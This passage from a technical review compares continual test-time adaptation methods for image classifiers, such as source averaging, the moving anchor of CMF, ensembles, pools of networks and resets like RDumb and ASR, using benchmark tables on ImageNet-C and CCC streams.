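|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 54.7 | 47.2 | 55.6 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| CoTTA | 40.6 | 51.2 | 59.5 | 50.1 | 53.1 |
| RoTTA | 45.9 | 47.3 | 52.9 | 52.3 | 52.5 |

With the best learning rates, the EMA teacher was 6.4 points better than the frozen one for CoTTA, about equal for RoTTA and 2.7 points worse for AdaContrast. Tuning improved the EMA versions by 5.6 to 8.4 points, but the frozen ones by at most 3.0. A frozen teacher's main advantage is therefore that it performs reasonably well with untuned settings.

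Accuracy still depends on the learning rate when the teacher is frozen. Multiplying CoTTA's default rate by ten on the long ImageNet-C stream reduced accuracy from 52.8% to 4.1% with the EMA teacher and from 35.4% to 25.7% with the frozen one. For RoTTA, the same increase reduced accuracy from 32.9% to 4.1% even with a frozen teacher. Freezing the teacher keeps the model that produces the student's targets constant, but unlike source averaging, it does not limit how far the student's weights can move.

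The best momentum also depends on the data. Roy and colleagues tested fixed values between 0.8 and 0.999 in another method with an EMA teacher. The choice hardly mattered at the mildest corruption severity, but larger values worked better on average at the highest. Even there, the best value differed between corruptions. Their own method, DMSE, therefore raises the momentum β when the student's predictions are uncertain, so that the teacher changes more slowly, and lowers it when the predictions are confident. This reduced the error on the short form of ImageNet-C to 58.1%, from 59.6% with a fixed β of 0.999, but made no difference on CIFAR100-C.

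Under this rule, the teacher would follow a collapsing student faster just when it should slow down, because the student becomes more confident as it collapses. DMSE guards against this by resetting the teacher to the source weights if the student's entropy falls below a threshold. Its error on the long form of ImageNet-C was 57.5%, so it avoided CoTTA's decline. However, the reset and a different loss may explain this as much as the variable momentum does.

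## What do moving anchors and averages of several adapted networks add?

Source averaging pulls the network towards the fixed source weights, while an EMA teacher adapts but gradually retains less of them. Several newer methods aim for something in between by letting the anchor move, varying the strength of the pull, or averaging several adapted networks.

### An anchor that learns

Lee and Chang (2024), in *Continual Momentum Filtering on Parameter Space for Online Test-Time Adaptation*, replaced ROID's fixed anchor with one that absorbs part of what the network learns. Their method, CMF, is based on the Kalman filter, a standard technique for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The unknown quantity here is a good set of weights, and the adapted weights serve as a noisy measurement of it. CMF stores an anchor a, which is its current estimate, and a number v for the uncertainty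 of that estimate. At the start, a = θ₀ and v = 0. Each batch then goes through four steps:

1. Gradient step: the network updates its weights to θ.
2. Prediction: the anchor moves slightly towards the source weights, and its uncertainty changes. a ← αa + (1 − α)θ₀ and v ← α²v + q.
3. Correction: the anchor moves towards the adapted weights. β = r/(v + r), then a ← βa + (1 − β)θ and v ← βv.
4. Averaging: the network moves slightly towards the anchor. θ ← αθ + (1 − α)a.

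The constant q represents how much the ideal weights may change between batches, and r = 1 − q represents the noise in the adapted weights. The defaults for images are α = 0.99 and q = 0.005. If q is 0, v stays at 0 and β at 1, so the anchor stays equal to the source weights and CMF becomes ordinary source averaging.

A full Kalman filter would track a covariance for every pair of weights, or about 2.8 billion numbers for the 53,000 trainable weights of a ResNet-50. Lee and Chang use a single number for all the weights. They also keep α, q and r fixed, so neither v nor β depends on the data. With the default settings, β falls to about 0.94 within roughly 30 batches. From then on, the anchor is a moving average with a fixed momentum and a small pull towards the source.

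The update rule also determines how strongly CMF constrains the network. The table gives calculated values for α = 0.99. The last column shows the greatest possible distance from the source weights, in multiples of the largest gradient step.

| q | Share of adapted weights entering the anchor per batch | Long-run half-life of a displacement, in batches | Distance limit, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
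| 0 (source averaging) | 0% | 69 | 99 |
| 0.00025 | 0.9% | 171 | 187 |
| 0.005 | 6.0% | 571 | 737 |

With the default q, the anchor follows any change that lasts more than a few dozen batches, so the long-run pull towards the source is about seven times weaker than in ROID. Lee and Chang used a smaller q of 0.00025 for a ResNet-50 on sequential ImageNet-C.

They compared the two anchors with the same losses on sequential streams, using three transformers (a ViT, a Swin and a data2vec network). These are the mean error rates of the three networks, in per cent:

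| Anchor | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-D109 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 48.3 | 48.6 | 44.6 | 57.7 |
| Fixed at the source | 45.6 | 44.8 | 44.0 | 57.9 |
| Moving (CMF) | 45.0 | 43.1 | 42.3 | 55.9 |

The moving anchor helped most on ImageNet-Sketch, where conditions never change, and least on ImageNet-C, where they change most often. It also reduced error by 1.5 to 2.9 points on streams that mixed all the domains in shuffled order. This fits the earlier finding that a fixed anchor undoes useful learning when the same mixture of conditions persists.

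Lee and Chang compared CMF only with source averaging at α = 0.99, so a weaker fixed pull might have given some of the same benefit. It would probably not have produced the Swin network's gain on ImageNet-C, however. In the sweep by Marsden and colleagues, weakening the pull to α = 0.999 raised that network's error by 2.2 points, whereas the moving anchor lowered it by 0.4.

The anchor still has to be pulled toward the source. When Lee and Chang removed this pull from the prediction step, the error rose for every network they tested. The value of q mattered much less on sequential ImageNet-C, where varying it from 0.0001 to 0.01 changed the error by 0.1 points for the ViT and 1.1 points for the data2vec network.

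CMF requires as many passes through the network as ROID but needs extra memory for the anchor. For the Swin network, total memory use rose by about 3%.

The method also worked on speech recognition, with a much stronger pull of α = 0.8. On recordings by volunteers, it reduced the word error rate of a data2vec network from 33.4% to 29.6%. SUTA, an existing method that resets the network to its source weights after every utterance, reached 30.3%. Without the resets, SUTA's error rate was 120.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. These results compare complete methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the anchor.

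### Pulls that depend on drift or depth

PeTTA, the method of Hoang and colleagues, keeps the source weights as a fixed anchor but pulls harder when the network has drifted further. It uses an EMA teacher. For each class, it compares a running average of the network's internal features with the average for the source network, and combines the differences into a drift score D between 0 and 1. The score sets both the strength λ of the penalty for leaving the source weights and the teacher's momentum β:

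λ = Dλ₀ and 1 − β = (1 − D)(1 − β₀),

where λ₀ and β₀ are constants. As the network drifts, the penalty grows and the teacher slows down. This is safer than setting the teacher's speed by confidence, as DMSE does, because a collapsing network's features still move away from the source. However, a large change that the new conditions require also counts as drift. Besides the second network, PeTTA needs feature averages for every class, computed before deployment.

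Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Versatile Framework for Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, vary the pull by layer. According to Lim and colleagues, the strength of the penalty depends on a layer's depth in the network. In general form, such a penalty is

Σ_l λ_l‖θ_l − θ₀,l‖²,

where l numbers the layers. This only requires one strength per layer and the stored source weights. The case for it is that the damage from wrong labels tends to begin in the layers nearest the output. A single strength must either restrain the early layers more than necessary or leave the late ones too free. Lim and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison, although their own method of resetting layers relies on the same observation.

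### Averaging one network's successive states

Test-Time Ensemble (TTE), the method that Kim and colleagues built on their evidence of linear connectivity, averages the successive states of one adapting network. It has two networks, an adapter with weights θ_a and an ensemble with weights θ_e. On each batch, both make predictions, and the ensemble's are the output. The adapter then takes a gradient step on an existing adaptation loss plus a distillation loss L, which measures how far its predictions are from a corrected version of the ensemble's. Finally, the ensemble moves towards the adapter:

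θ_e ← mθ_e + (1 − m)θ_a, with m = e^(−L/τ).

The constant τ is 10 for a ViT and 1 for a ResNet-50. If L is 0.1, the momentum m is 0.99 for the ViT and 0.90 for the ResNet. In the final average, the weight of the adapter's state after batch i is (1 − mᵢ) times the product of the momenta of all later batches.

The ensemble moves faster when the two networks' predictions differ more, the opposite of PeTTA's response to drift. Kim and colleagues intend this to help the ensemble take in new knowledge quickly when conditions change. But the predictions may also differ because the adapter is failing, so TTE needs a separate defence against collapse. TTE keeps a running average of the adapter's class predictions. If the ensemble's prediction for an image resembles that average, TTE subtracts a multiple of the average from the prediction before using it as a target. This reduces the target's weight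 on the classes that the adapter has predicted most often.

Kim and colleagues tested different ways of averaging on class-correlated ImageNet-C streams. The base method was DeYO, which learns from images whose predictions change when the objects in them are scrambled. The ResNet used group normalisation. These are the mean accuracies, in per cent:

| Averaging | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| DeYO alone | 40.8 | 61.3 |
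| TTE, m = 0.999 | 43.0 | 62.0 |
| TTE, m = 0.99 | 49.3 | 65.0 |
| TTE, m = 0.9 | 50.6 | 64.8 |
| TTE, m = 0.5 | 50.7 | 64.6 |
| TTE, adaptive m | 50.7 | 65.2 |
| TTE, equal average of saved states | 47.4 | 64.7 |

Lowering the momentum from 0.999 mattered much more than making it adaptive. At m = 0.5, the last five states make up 97% of the average, and they are probably very similar. The ResNet's gain is therefore unlikely to come from combining knowledge of different conditions, as in the experiment with four separately adapted copies. It seems more plausible that the ResNet gains because the teacher keeps up with the adapter. Adaptive momentum was more useful when the corruptions followed one another without restarts, where it raised the ViT's accuracy by 1.8 points over a constant 0.99.

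On that continuous stream, DeYO's accuracy with the ResNet was 2.8%, compared with 30.6% for the unadapted network. Adding TTE raised it to 49.7%. Averaging alone probably would not have done this, because TENT with averaging, ordinary distillation and dropout still collapsed in an earlier test on shot noise. However, because TTE corrects for frequent classes, TTE with its default settings did worse than DeYO alone when images of one class really did arrive for more than 100 updates in a row.

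TTE adds one forward pass per image and a second set of trainable weights. DeYO with a ViT took 11 minutes 49 seconds to process 100,000 images without TTE and 15 minutes 47 seconds with it. CoTTA took 81 minutes.

### A pool of specialised networks

TTE has only one adapter, so learning about snow can overwrite what the adapter learned about fog. Vray, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *ReservoirTTA*, keep a pool of networks instead and adapt each to a different kind of image. The method handles a batch as follows:

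1. Compute the batch's style from simple statistics of the early layers of VGG, a separate pre-trained image network. These statistics capture low-level appearance rather than the objects shown.
2. Compare the style with the groups found so far. If it matches none of them, start a new group with its own network.
3. Adapt the network assigned to that group, using an existing method such as EATA or ROID.
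4. Predict with a weighted average of the pool's parameters, θ = Σ_k w_kθ_k, where θ_k is the k-th network and the shares w_k add up to 1.

The pool keeps a network adapted to fog while the stream contains other conditions, so adaptation can resume from that network when fog returns. The groups need not match the benchmark's labels. For example, defocus blur and zoom blur can share a network because their style statistics are nearly identical.

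If only the normalisation scales and shifts adapt, the pool takes little storage. Ten sets of these parameters for a ResNet-50 would be about 2% of the network's size. The method also has to run the early VGG layers on every batch.

Vray and colleagues support the design with a bound on the risk that a network leaves its stability region. They define this region as all weights within a distance R of θ*, the best weights for the current task, and assume that adaptation leads to collapse outside it. Under plain gradient descent, they estimate the variance of the weights after t batches as

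Var[θ_t] ≈ tη²V,

where V is the average variance of the gradient. The bound is then

Pr(‖θ_t − θ*‖ > R) ≤ Var[θ_t] / (R − ‖θ₀ − θ*‖)².

The bound requires the source weights to lie inside the stability region. Vray and colleagues also assume that the expected weights approach θ* and are closer to it than the source weights are. The bound then follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean.

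Without averaging, the variance grows with every batch, so the bound eventually becomes useless. Source averaging changes the estimate to

Var[θ_t] ≈ η²V α²(1 − α²ᵗ)/(1 − α²),

which never exceeds η²Vα²/(1 − α²). For α = 0.99, this limit is about 49η²V, the variance that plain gradient descent reaches after 49 batches.

These results cover random wandering but not error accumulation, because the variance estimate treats the noise in different batches as independent. The assumption about the expected weights also rules out the steady bias that causes collapse, and this bias can move a network in the wrong direction even when its variance is small.

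The bound also applies to one network with one target θ*. When conditions change, the target moves, and weights inside the safe region for fog may lie outside the one for snow. This is the argument for using a pool of networks, but each network still trains on its own predictions.

### The same methods on long streams

Lim and colleagues ran CMF, PeTTA and ReservoirTTA in a common code base, which makes the results easier to compare than those in the original papers. They added ReservoirTTA to ROID, EATA and ETA, which is EATA without its penalty for moving away from the source weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a ResNet-50. The CCC figures are means over nine streams, and the last column is the mean over 20 passes through four of the hardest ImageNet-C corruptions.

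| Method | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard | Repeated corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source network | 33.89 | 16.87 | 1.27 | 3.08 |
| ROID (fixed anchor) | 49.88 | 40.47 | 12.48 | 37.96 |
| CMF (moving anchor) | 49.31 | 40.61 | 0.89 | 39.35 |
| PeTTA | 36.89 | 22.64 | 6.00 | 12.65 |
| ROID + ReservoirTTA | 50.86 | 40.89 | 13.71 | 36.84 |
| ETA | 43.24 | 19.03 | 0.32 | 35.88 |
| ETA + ReservoirTTA | 48.86 | 42.03 | 1.15 | – |
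| EATA | 49.52 | 39.19 | 0.82 | 36.32 |
| EATA + ReservoirTTA | 51.51 | 42.03 | 7.58 | – |

CMF and ROID are within a point of each other on the easy and medium streams, and equal at 48.6% on the long form of ImageNet-C. CMF is better on the repeated corruptions, where there is useful knowledge to retain. On the hard streams, however, CMF is less accurate than the source network in eight of nine cases, while ROID is more accurate in all nine. The two methods use the same kinds of loss, image weighting and prior correction, so the moving anchor is the most likely reason for the difference.

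Adapting with a fixed anchor can also be worse than not adapting at all. With a ViT on the hard streams, ROID averaged 14.30% accuracy and CMF 1.79%, compared with 14.83% for the unadapted network. ROID's results also varied widely between streams.

PeTTA avoids collapse on all three difficulty levels, but learns much less than ROID on the easy and medium ones. It also appears to adapt slowly to changes. On the medium streams, its mean accuracy was 19.4% when conditions changed fastest and 26.0% when they changed slowest, while ROID's rose only from 38.8% to 42.1%. PeTTA may therefore avoid collapse on the hard streams partly because it adapts little.

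ReservoirTTA helps most when the underlying method is unstable. It more than doubled ETA's accuracy on the medium streams, but on the hard streams ETA with ReservoirTTA still did slightly worse than the source network. Using separate networks does not prevent collapse if each has an unsafe update rule. The medium results may contain a copying error, because the scores for ETA and EATA with ReservoirTTA are identical on all nine streams.

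Adding ReservoirTTA to ROID improved results on CCC by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, though it raised the lowest score on a hard stream from 8.7% to 11.8%. It lowered ROID's accuracy on the repeated corruptions, the kind of stream the pool is meant for. The gap was largest on the first pass, at 31.5% compared with 35.3% for ROID alone, and had narrowed to about one point by the twentieth. Dividing the data among several networks gives each one less to learn from, which may explain the slow start. Also, three of the four corruptions are types of noise, so a single network could have reused much of what it learned.

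### How a moving anchor can inherit errors

A fixed anchor contains none of the errors the network picks up after deployment, but CMF's anchor can absorb them. With the default settings, each batch blends the adapted weights into the anchor at a 6% share, whether those weights are good or bad. If a steady bias pushes the network in one direction, the anchor eventually moves about 86% as far from the source as the network does. Averaging then pulls the network towards weights that contain most of the same error.

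With its weaker pull, CMF also fails to stop some slower runaways that source averaging would stop. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.00025, source averaging at α = 0.99 stops a runaway if the downward curvature of the loss is below about 40. The threshold for CMF is about 5 with the default q and about 21 with q = 0.00025, so the risk depends strongly on q. A Kalman filter can give a bad measurement less weight by raising the noise setting r for that measurement, but CMF keeps r fixed.

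This is a plausible explanation for the collapse on the hard CCC streams, but neither Lee and Chang nor Lim and colleagues tested it by varying q on those streams.

In an experiment by Lee and Chang, a moving anchor did worse than a fixed one when the updates were harmful. They adapted a ViT to the sequential domains of ImageNet-D109 with plain entropy as the loss. Without averaging, this raised the error from 53.6% to 83.3%. The error was 54.5% with a fixed anchor and 60.9% with a moving one. With ROID's safer weighted loss, the moving anchor did better, with an error of 44.4% compared with 46.0% for the fixed one. Lowering the learning rate also reduced the moving anchor's error with plain entropy, from 60.9% to 54.1%.

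Lim and colleagues found a similar effect in their extension of ROID, which pulls the network towards averages of its earlier adapted weights. They delayed its partial resets so that these averages included more weights from a failing network. Mean accuracy on the repeated corruptions fell from 41.6% to 38.1%. When the extension used ETA instead of ROID, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 28.3%, well below the 35.9% that ETA reached alone. The delay also kept the failing network in use for longer, so the change in the averages may account for only part of the loss.

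## Are occasional resets better than continuous averaging on very long streams?

A reset returns the adapting weights to the source weights all at once. Occasional resets follow the source-averaging rule, θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ₀, with α = 0 on the batch where a reset happens and α = 1 on every batch between resets.

Over 1,000 batches, source averaging erases old updates about as thoroughly as a reset does. With α = 0.99, only 0.004% of an earlier displacement remains. But under plain gradient descent, a network that resets every 1,000 batches can move as far as 1,000 maximum-size steps from its source weights, compared with 99 under source averaging. This leaves it freer to adapt, but also lets its errors build up unchecked until the next reset.

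Resets also recover a collapsed network more reliably than source averaging does. A full reset restores the source weights in one step, so gradients cannot push the network back into collapse partway through, as they can under source averaging. It also doesn't depend on linear mode connectivity, because the network never uses weights between the collapsed and source weights. However, the network loses everything useful it has learned since the last reset.

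### RDumb, a deliberately simple baseline

Press and colleagues proposed periodic resets as a baseline when they introduced CCC. Their method, RDumb, adapts with ETA (EATA without its penalty) and restores all the source weights every 1,000 batches of 64 images. They chose this interval using ImageNet-C corruptions that they had held out. A full CCC stream therefore has about 117 resets. These are the mean accuracies with a ResNet-50, in per cent:

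| Method | ImageNet-C, long form | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source network | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

RDumb is ETA plus resets, which raised accuracy on the medium streams from 1.1% to 38.9%. The resets also worked better than EATA's penalty, which restrains the same learning rule at every step. Press and colleagues repeated the comparison on the medium streams with nine network architectures. RDumb beat EATA on seven and was within 0.4 points on the other two. The largest gap was with a ViT, where RDumb reached 50.2%, the unadapted network 42.0% and EATA 38.5%.

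A method as simple as resetting every 1,000 batches can win on CCC because networks adapt quickly and the streams are very long. A network that regains most of its accuracy within a few hundred batches loses little from each reset, while a method whose errors grow even slowly has over 100,000 batches in which to collapse.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation*, measured how much the interval matters. They ran three methods on 902,200 images from CCC's medium level, with full resets at intervals from 50 to 5,000 batches. One of the methods, RPL, trains on pseudo-labels with a loss that tolerates some wrong ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a selection of intervals:

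| Method | No resets | 50 | 250 | 750 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 15.9 | 31.9 | 36.6 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 37.8 | 34.9 |
| EATA | 39.1 | 35.3 | 41.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| RPL | 29.9 | 30.8 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

The best reset interval was 750 batches for TENT and EATA but 2,500 for RPL. A rough choice is usually good enough, since EATA's accuracy varied by only 0.6 points across intervals from 500 to 3,000 batches. Very frequent resets are worse for EATA than no resets, because the network spends most of its time relearning.

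### Adding resets to source averaging

Press and colleagues did not test source averaging. Lim and colleagues did, by running ROID alone, with RDumb's periodic resets, and with their own method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR). The table gives mean accuracy over the nine streams at each level of CCC, in per cent, with a ResNet-50:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source network | 33.89 | 16.87 | 1.27 |
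| ETA + periodic resets (RDumb) | 49.47 | 39.42 | 9.77 |
| ROID | 49.88 | 40.47 | 12.48 |
| ROID + periodic resets | 49.69 | 40.05 | 15.41 |
| ROID + ASR | 51.41 | 42.80 | 22.21 |

ROID without resets beat RDumb at every level, but ROID also has a different loss and a prior correction, so this doesn't prove that averaging is better than resetting. A fair test would replace ROID's averaging with resets and keep everything else the same, but Lim and colleagues always kept the averaging when they added resets.

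Periodic resets raised ROID's accuracy by 2.9 points on the hard streams. Since averaging already erases old updates within a few hundred batches, resets should help most when the network's own gradients keep it stuck in a bad state. The results for single streams support this. The average gain was 0.7 points where conditions changed fastest, 3.4 at the middle speed and 4.8 where they changed slowest and errors had more time to reinforce each other under one set of conditions. CMF, whose moving anchor can pick up errors, improved far more, from 0.89% to 15.04% accuracy.

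On the easy and medium streams, where ROID is stable, the same resets mostly discarded useful learning and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 and 0.4 points.

### Choosing when and where to reset

Lim and colleagues measured that harm by comparing ETA's accuracy over the ten batches before and after each full reset. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, while the rest raised it by 4.3. After a harmful reset, the network needed an average of 214 batches to regain its best accuracy from the ten batches before. This probably overstates the delay, because the best of ten noisy values tends to be higher than the network's typical accuracy.

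ASR tries to avoid these losses by resetting only when the predictions narrow, and often only part of the network. It handles each batch as follows:

1. Average the network's raw outputs (logits) over the batch and convert the result to class probabilities p̂. Compute the concentration C = Σ_c p̂_c log p̂_c, which is the negative of the entropy. With 1,000 classes, it runs from −6.9 when all classes are equally likely to 0 when one class has all the probability.
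2. Compare C with C̄, a running average of its earlier values. If C is no higher than C̄, update C̄ and carry on.
3. If C is higher, reset a share r of the layers, starting from the output. For a ResNet-50, r = 0.5 + 20(C − C̄), up to a maximum of 1. An excess of 0.01 resets the last 70% of the layers, and an excess of 0.025 resets them all.
4. After a reset, restart C̄ from a preset value that is high enough to delay the next one.

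Because damage from wrong labels tends to begin in the last layers, the early layers can often keep what they have learned.

The concentration was a good warning signal for ETA on the hard streams, where its correlation with accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88. Averaging the logits first gives more influence to confident predictions, which also drive the weight updates. When Lim and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, accuracy on a hard stream was only 0.69%.

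A run of images from one class also raises the concentration, even when the network is working well. The running average partly allows for this, and ASR still raised ROID's accuracy from 48.3% to 49.1% on a class-correlated version of the long ImageNet-C stream. Unnecessary resets may not do much harm. In another test on the long ImageNet-C stream, Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold so that more resets occurred while the network was adapting properly, and accuracy improved.

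ASR also tries to recover useful knowledge that a reset has erased. It adds a penalty

λ_F Σᵢ F̄ᵢ(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²,

where θ̄ is an average of earlier adapted weights and F̄ᵢ is the importance of weight i, estimated from squared gradients as in EATA. Between resets, ASR averages all the network's states equally. At each reset it blends the result into θ̄ with a 10% share. An ordinary exponential average would favour the last states before a reset, which are the most likely to be damaged. The strength λ_F is 5φ², where φ is the share of images on which the adapting and source networks predict different classes.

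### What produces ASR's gain?

Lim and colleagues tested the parts of ASR on one stream per level. All the versions in this table include ROID's source averaging, and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID alone | 49.74 | 40.19 | 11.81 |
| Full resets every 1,000 batches | 49.56 | 39.77 | 14.06 |
| ASR's resets without its other parts | 50.70 | 41.72 | 19.36 |
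| Complete ASR | 51.19 | 42.42 | 21.36 |
| Complete ASR, but resets every 20,000 batches | 49.83 | 40.58 | 17.16 |
| Complete ASR, but always resetting all layers | 49.83 | 40.35 | 15.99 |
| Complete ASR, but always resetting the last half | 50.91 | 42.07 | 20.80 |

On the hard stream, the resets alone account for 7.6 of the 9.6 points that ASR adds to ROID. Sparing the early layers matters most, as accuracy falls by 5.4 points, to 15.99%, when they are reset too. The formula for r adds little, since resetting exactly half of the layers every time does almost as well.

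The timing of resets also matters. Resetting every 20,000 batches, the best fixed interval, was 4.2 points worse than using the trigger. But not every trigger helps. SAR, a method by Niu and colleagues, resets the network only when its confidence becomes extremely high, and adding that rule to ROID reduced accuracy on the hard stream to 5.29%.

With a fixed reset interval of 1,000 batches, the complete ASR method fell to 1.10% on the hard stream and 15.96% on the easy one. This is hard to explain, because ROID tolerates full resets at the same interval. Some part of ASR other than the resets themselves apparently fails when resets are frequent.

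ASR is also slower than ROID, taking 0.200 seconds per batch compared with 0.125. Lim and colleagues tuned ASR's settings on 5% of one hard stream and used them for all the ResNet-50 tests. This modest tuning may slightly favour ASR on the hard level, where its advantage is largest.

### Irregular shifts

CCC changes conditions on a regular schedule, which may suit a method that resets on a regular schedule. Lim and colleagues therefore built a variant in which the time spent on each corruption varies at random among three lengths. They compared it with one original stream at the easy and hard levels. On the easy level, no method based on ROID changed by more than half a point. On the hard level, the accuracies in per cent were:

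| Method | Regular shifts | Irregular shifts |
|---|---|---|
| ROID | 9.63 | 16.51 |
| ROID + periodic resets | 14.03 | 15.99 |
| ROID + ASR | 21.22 | 21.56 |

With irregular shifts, periodic resets no longer helped ROID. Lim and colleagues conclude that a fixed schedule can hinder adaptation when changes are unpredictable. But ROID with periodic resets did better on the irregular stream than on the regular one, and lost its lead because ROID alone improved by 6.9 points. ROID's accuracy on the nine original hard streams ranged from 8.7% to 17.1%, so a difference of this size between two single streams could be chance. The result for ASR is more convincing because ASR was well ahead on both streams.

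### Partial resets

A reset can also move all the weights part of the way to the source. Wang, Li and colleagues use

θ ← 0.2θ + 0.75θ₀,

and call the method shrink-restore. One such step removes 80% of the network's displacement, as much as 160 batches of source averaging at α = 0.99.

The two shares add up to 0.95, so the step also shrinks all the weights by 5% of their source values, which is meant to stop them growing over a long run. In a ResNet-50 that adapts only scales and shifts, each later normalisation layer cancels this uniform shrinkage, so it mainly just makes the final predictions slightly less confident.

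Changing predictions trigger the step. After each update, the method runs the same images through the current network and the one from the previous step, and finds the images whose predicted class has changed. It then adds up

F = Σ c_t(c_t − c_{t−1})

over those images, where c_t and c_{t−1} are the two networks' confidences. Wang, Li and colleagues observed that a smoothed version of F falls at first, as the network settles, and later begins to fluctuate. In their tests, accuracy suffered when these fluctuations began, so the method acts once F has risen by a set proportion above its minimum.

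With full resets, this trigger gave accuracies of 39.0% for TENT, 43.4% for EATA and 38.7% for RPL on the 902,200 images used in the interval tests, each within about 0.3 points of the best fixed interval. Its main advantage is therefore that it avoids the search for an interval, although the proportion by which F must rise still has to be chosen.

Mixing has a smaller and less certain effect. In an ablation on a medium subset of the same size, shrink-restore reached 46.58% and full resets with the same trigger reached 46.10%. But in its interval tests, the paper reports 43.44% for what appears to be the same full-reset method. The 2.66-point difference between the two full-reset results is more than five times the 0.48-point gain from mixing.

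*RDumb++* found the opposite on medium CCC streams of 1 million images. This extension of RDumb resets when the entropy of the predictions departs sharply from its recent average. Full resets gave a mean accuracy of 44.2%, while moving halfway to the source gave 41.7%, about the same as RDumb's 41.6%. Full resets were also better, by 2.1 points, with a second trigger based on changes in the predicted class probabilities. But the paper reports 44.3% for moving halfway in a separate test, so this evidence is inconsistent as well.

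Shrink-restore keeps 20% of the adaptation, while *RDumb++* keeps 50%. If a reset is triggered after errors have built up, keeping half of the adaptation also keeps half of the harmful changes. ASR's experiments support partial resets more strongly, but ASR keeps whole early layers instead of a fraction of every weight.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation*, revised shrink-restore so that the source share depends on the changes in prediction:

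s = F_t/(F_t + F_min),

where F_t is the current smoothed value and F_min the lowest so far. The adapted weights get the remaining share, 1 − s, so the weights no longer shrink. Since F_t cannot be below F_min, the source always gets at least half. If F has doubled since its minimum, the source gets two thirds. The revised trigger requires F to rise by more than a constant times the square root of the time since the minimum.

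On full CCC streams, the revision raised accuracy from 42.2% to 43.7% on the medium level but barely changed it on the easy level (51.2% to 51.4%) or the hard one (12.9% to 12.7%). The revision changed both the trigger and the mixing rule, so it is unclear which of them helped on the medium level. Both versions beat RDumb on all three levels.

### Do resets help a ViT on the hard streams?

With a ViT-b-16 on CCC's hard level, Lim and colleagues found that resets nearly double ROID's accuracy. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* reports that every method with resets does worse than plain ROID. That paper introduces RMemSafe, an extension of ROID that weakens the pull towards the source when the source network is uncertain. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation over nine streams:

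| Network and method | Lim and colleagues | RMemSafe paper |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, source | 1.3 ± 0.0 | 1.3 ± 0.5 |
| ResNet-50, ROID | 12.5 ± 2.6 | 13.9 ± 8.6 |
| ResNet-50, ROID + periodic resets | 15.4 ± 1.5 | 13.2 ± 8.0 |
| ResNet-50, ROID + ASR | 22.2 ± 1.2 | 15.4 ± 9.4 |
| ViT, source | 14.8 ± 0.6 | 13.4 ± 5.8 |
| ViT, ROID | 14.3 ± 8.2 | 24.0 ± 10.8 |
| ViT, ROID + periodic resets | 25.7 ± 1.4 | 23.5 ± 10.6 |
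| ViT, ROID + ASR | 28.1 ± 0.6 | 16.0 ± 16.3 |

The streams differ in length. Lim and colleagues used 7.5 million images per stream, or about 117,000 batches. The RMemSafe paper gives a length of 50,000 images, or 782 batches of 64. That cannot be right for every run, because a method that resets every 1,000 batches would then never reset and would match plain ROID exactly. One of the plotted runs has 3,128 batches, which is still 37 times shorter than the streams Lim and colleagues used.

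Plain ROID may have done so much better in the RMemSafe tests because the streams were short and ended before it failed. Lim and colleagues found that ROID with a ViT beat the source network on only three of the nine hard streams. Its accuracy averaged 24.7% on those three, close to the 24.0% on the short streams, and 9.1% on the other six. With periodic resets, it averaged 25.1% on the three and 26.0% on the six. Resets therefore made almost no difference where ROID stayed stable, but greatly improved its accuracy where it had failed.

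Resets caused ASR's low accuracy on the short streams, since suppressing them while the source network was uncertain brought RMemSafe with ASR back to about ROID's level. The settings may be responsible. Lim and colleagues used one set for each architecture, while the RMemSafe paper lists reset settings that vary with the difficulty level. In Lim and colleagues' ViT settings, the threshold C̄ starts above the highest possible concentration and closes at most 0.1% of the gap per batch. At least 46% of the gap would remain after 782 batches, so only a severe narrowing of the predictions could have triggered a reset. Resets should therefore have been rare on such short streams with those settings.

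The data also differ, because the RMemSafe researchers used locally stored copies of CCC. They report that these copies made the hard level about 7 points harder for all methods without changing their ranking, but the published figures do not support this. On the local copies, ROID did 1.5 points better than in Lim and colleagues' ResNet-50 results, while periodic resets did 2.2 points worse and ASR did 6.8 points worse. The RMemSafe paper also quotes Lim and colleagues' errors for ROID as about 79% without periodic resets and about 80% with them, but the tables in Lim and colleagues' paper give 87.5% and 84.6%.

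The local streams also lack the constant difficulty that CCC was designed to have. At the medium level, the unadapted ResNet-50 scored 25.7% on the local streams with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, compared with 16.9% and 0.2 points on the full streams. Short excerpts that each cover only a few corruptions would produce this kind of variation.

The results vary too much for nine streams to establish that resets harm a ViT. Plain ROID led periodic resets by only 0.5 points. It led RMemSafe with ASR by 7.2 points, but a paired test gave p = 0.052, which the researchers treat as no reliable difference. The researchers suggest that resets fail because they return the network to a poor source, but acknowledge that ASR still helped the ResNet-50, whose source network is far worse than the ViT's.

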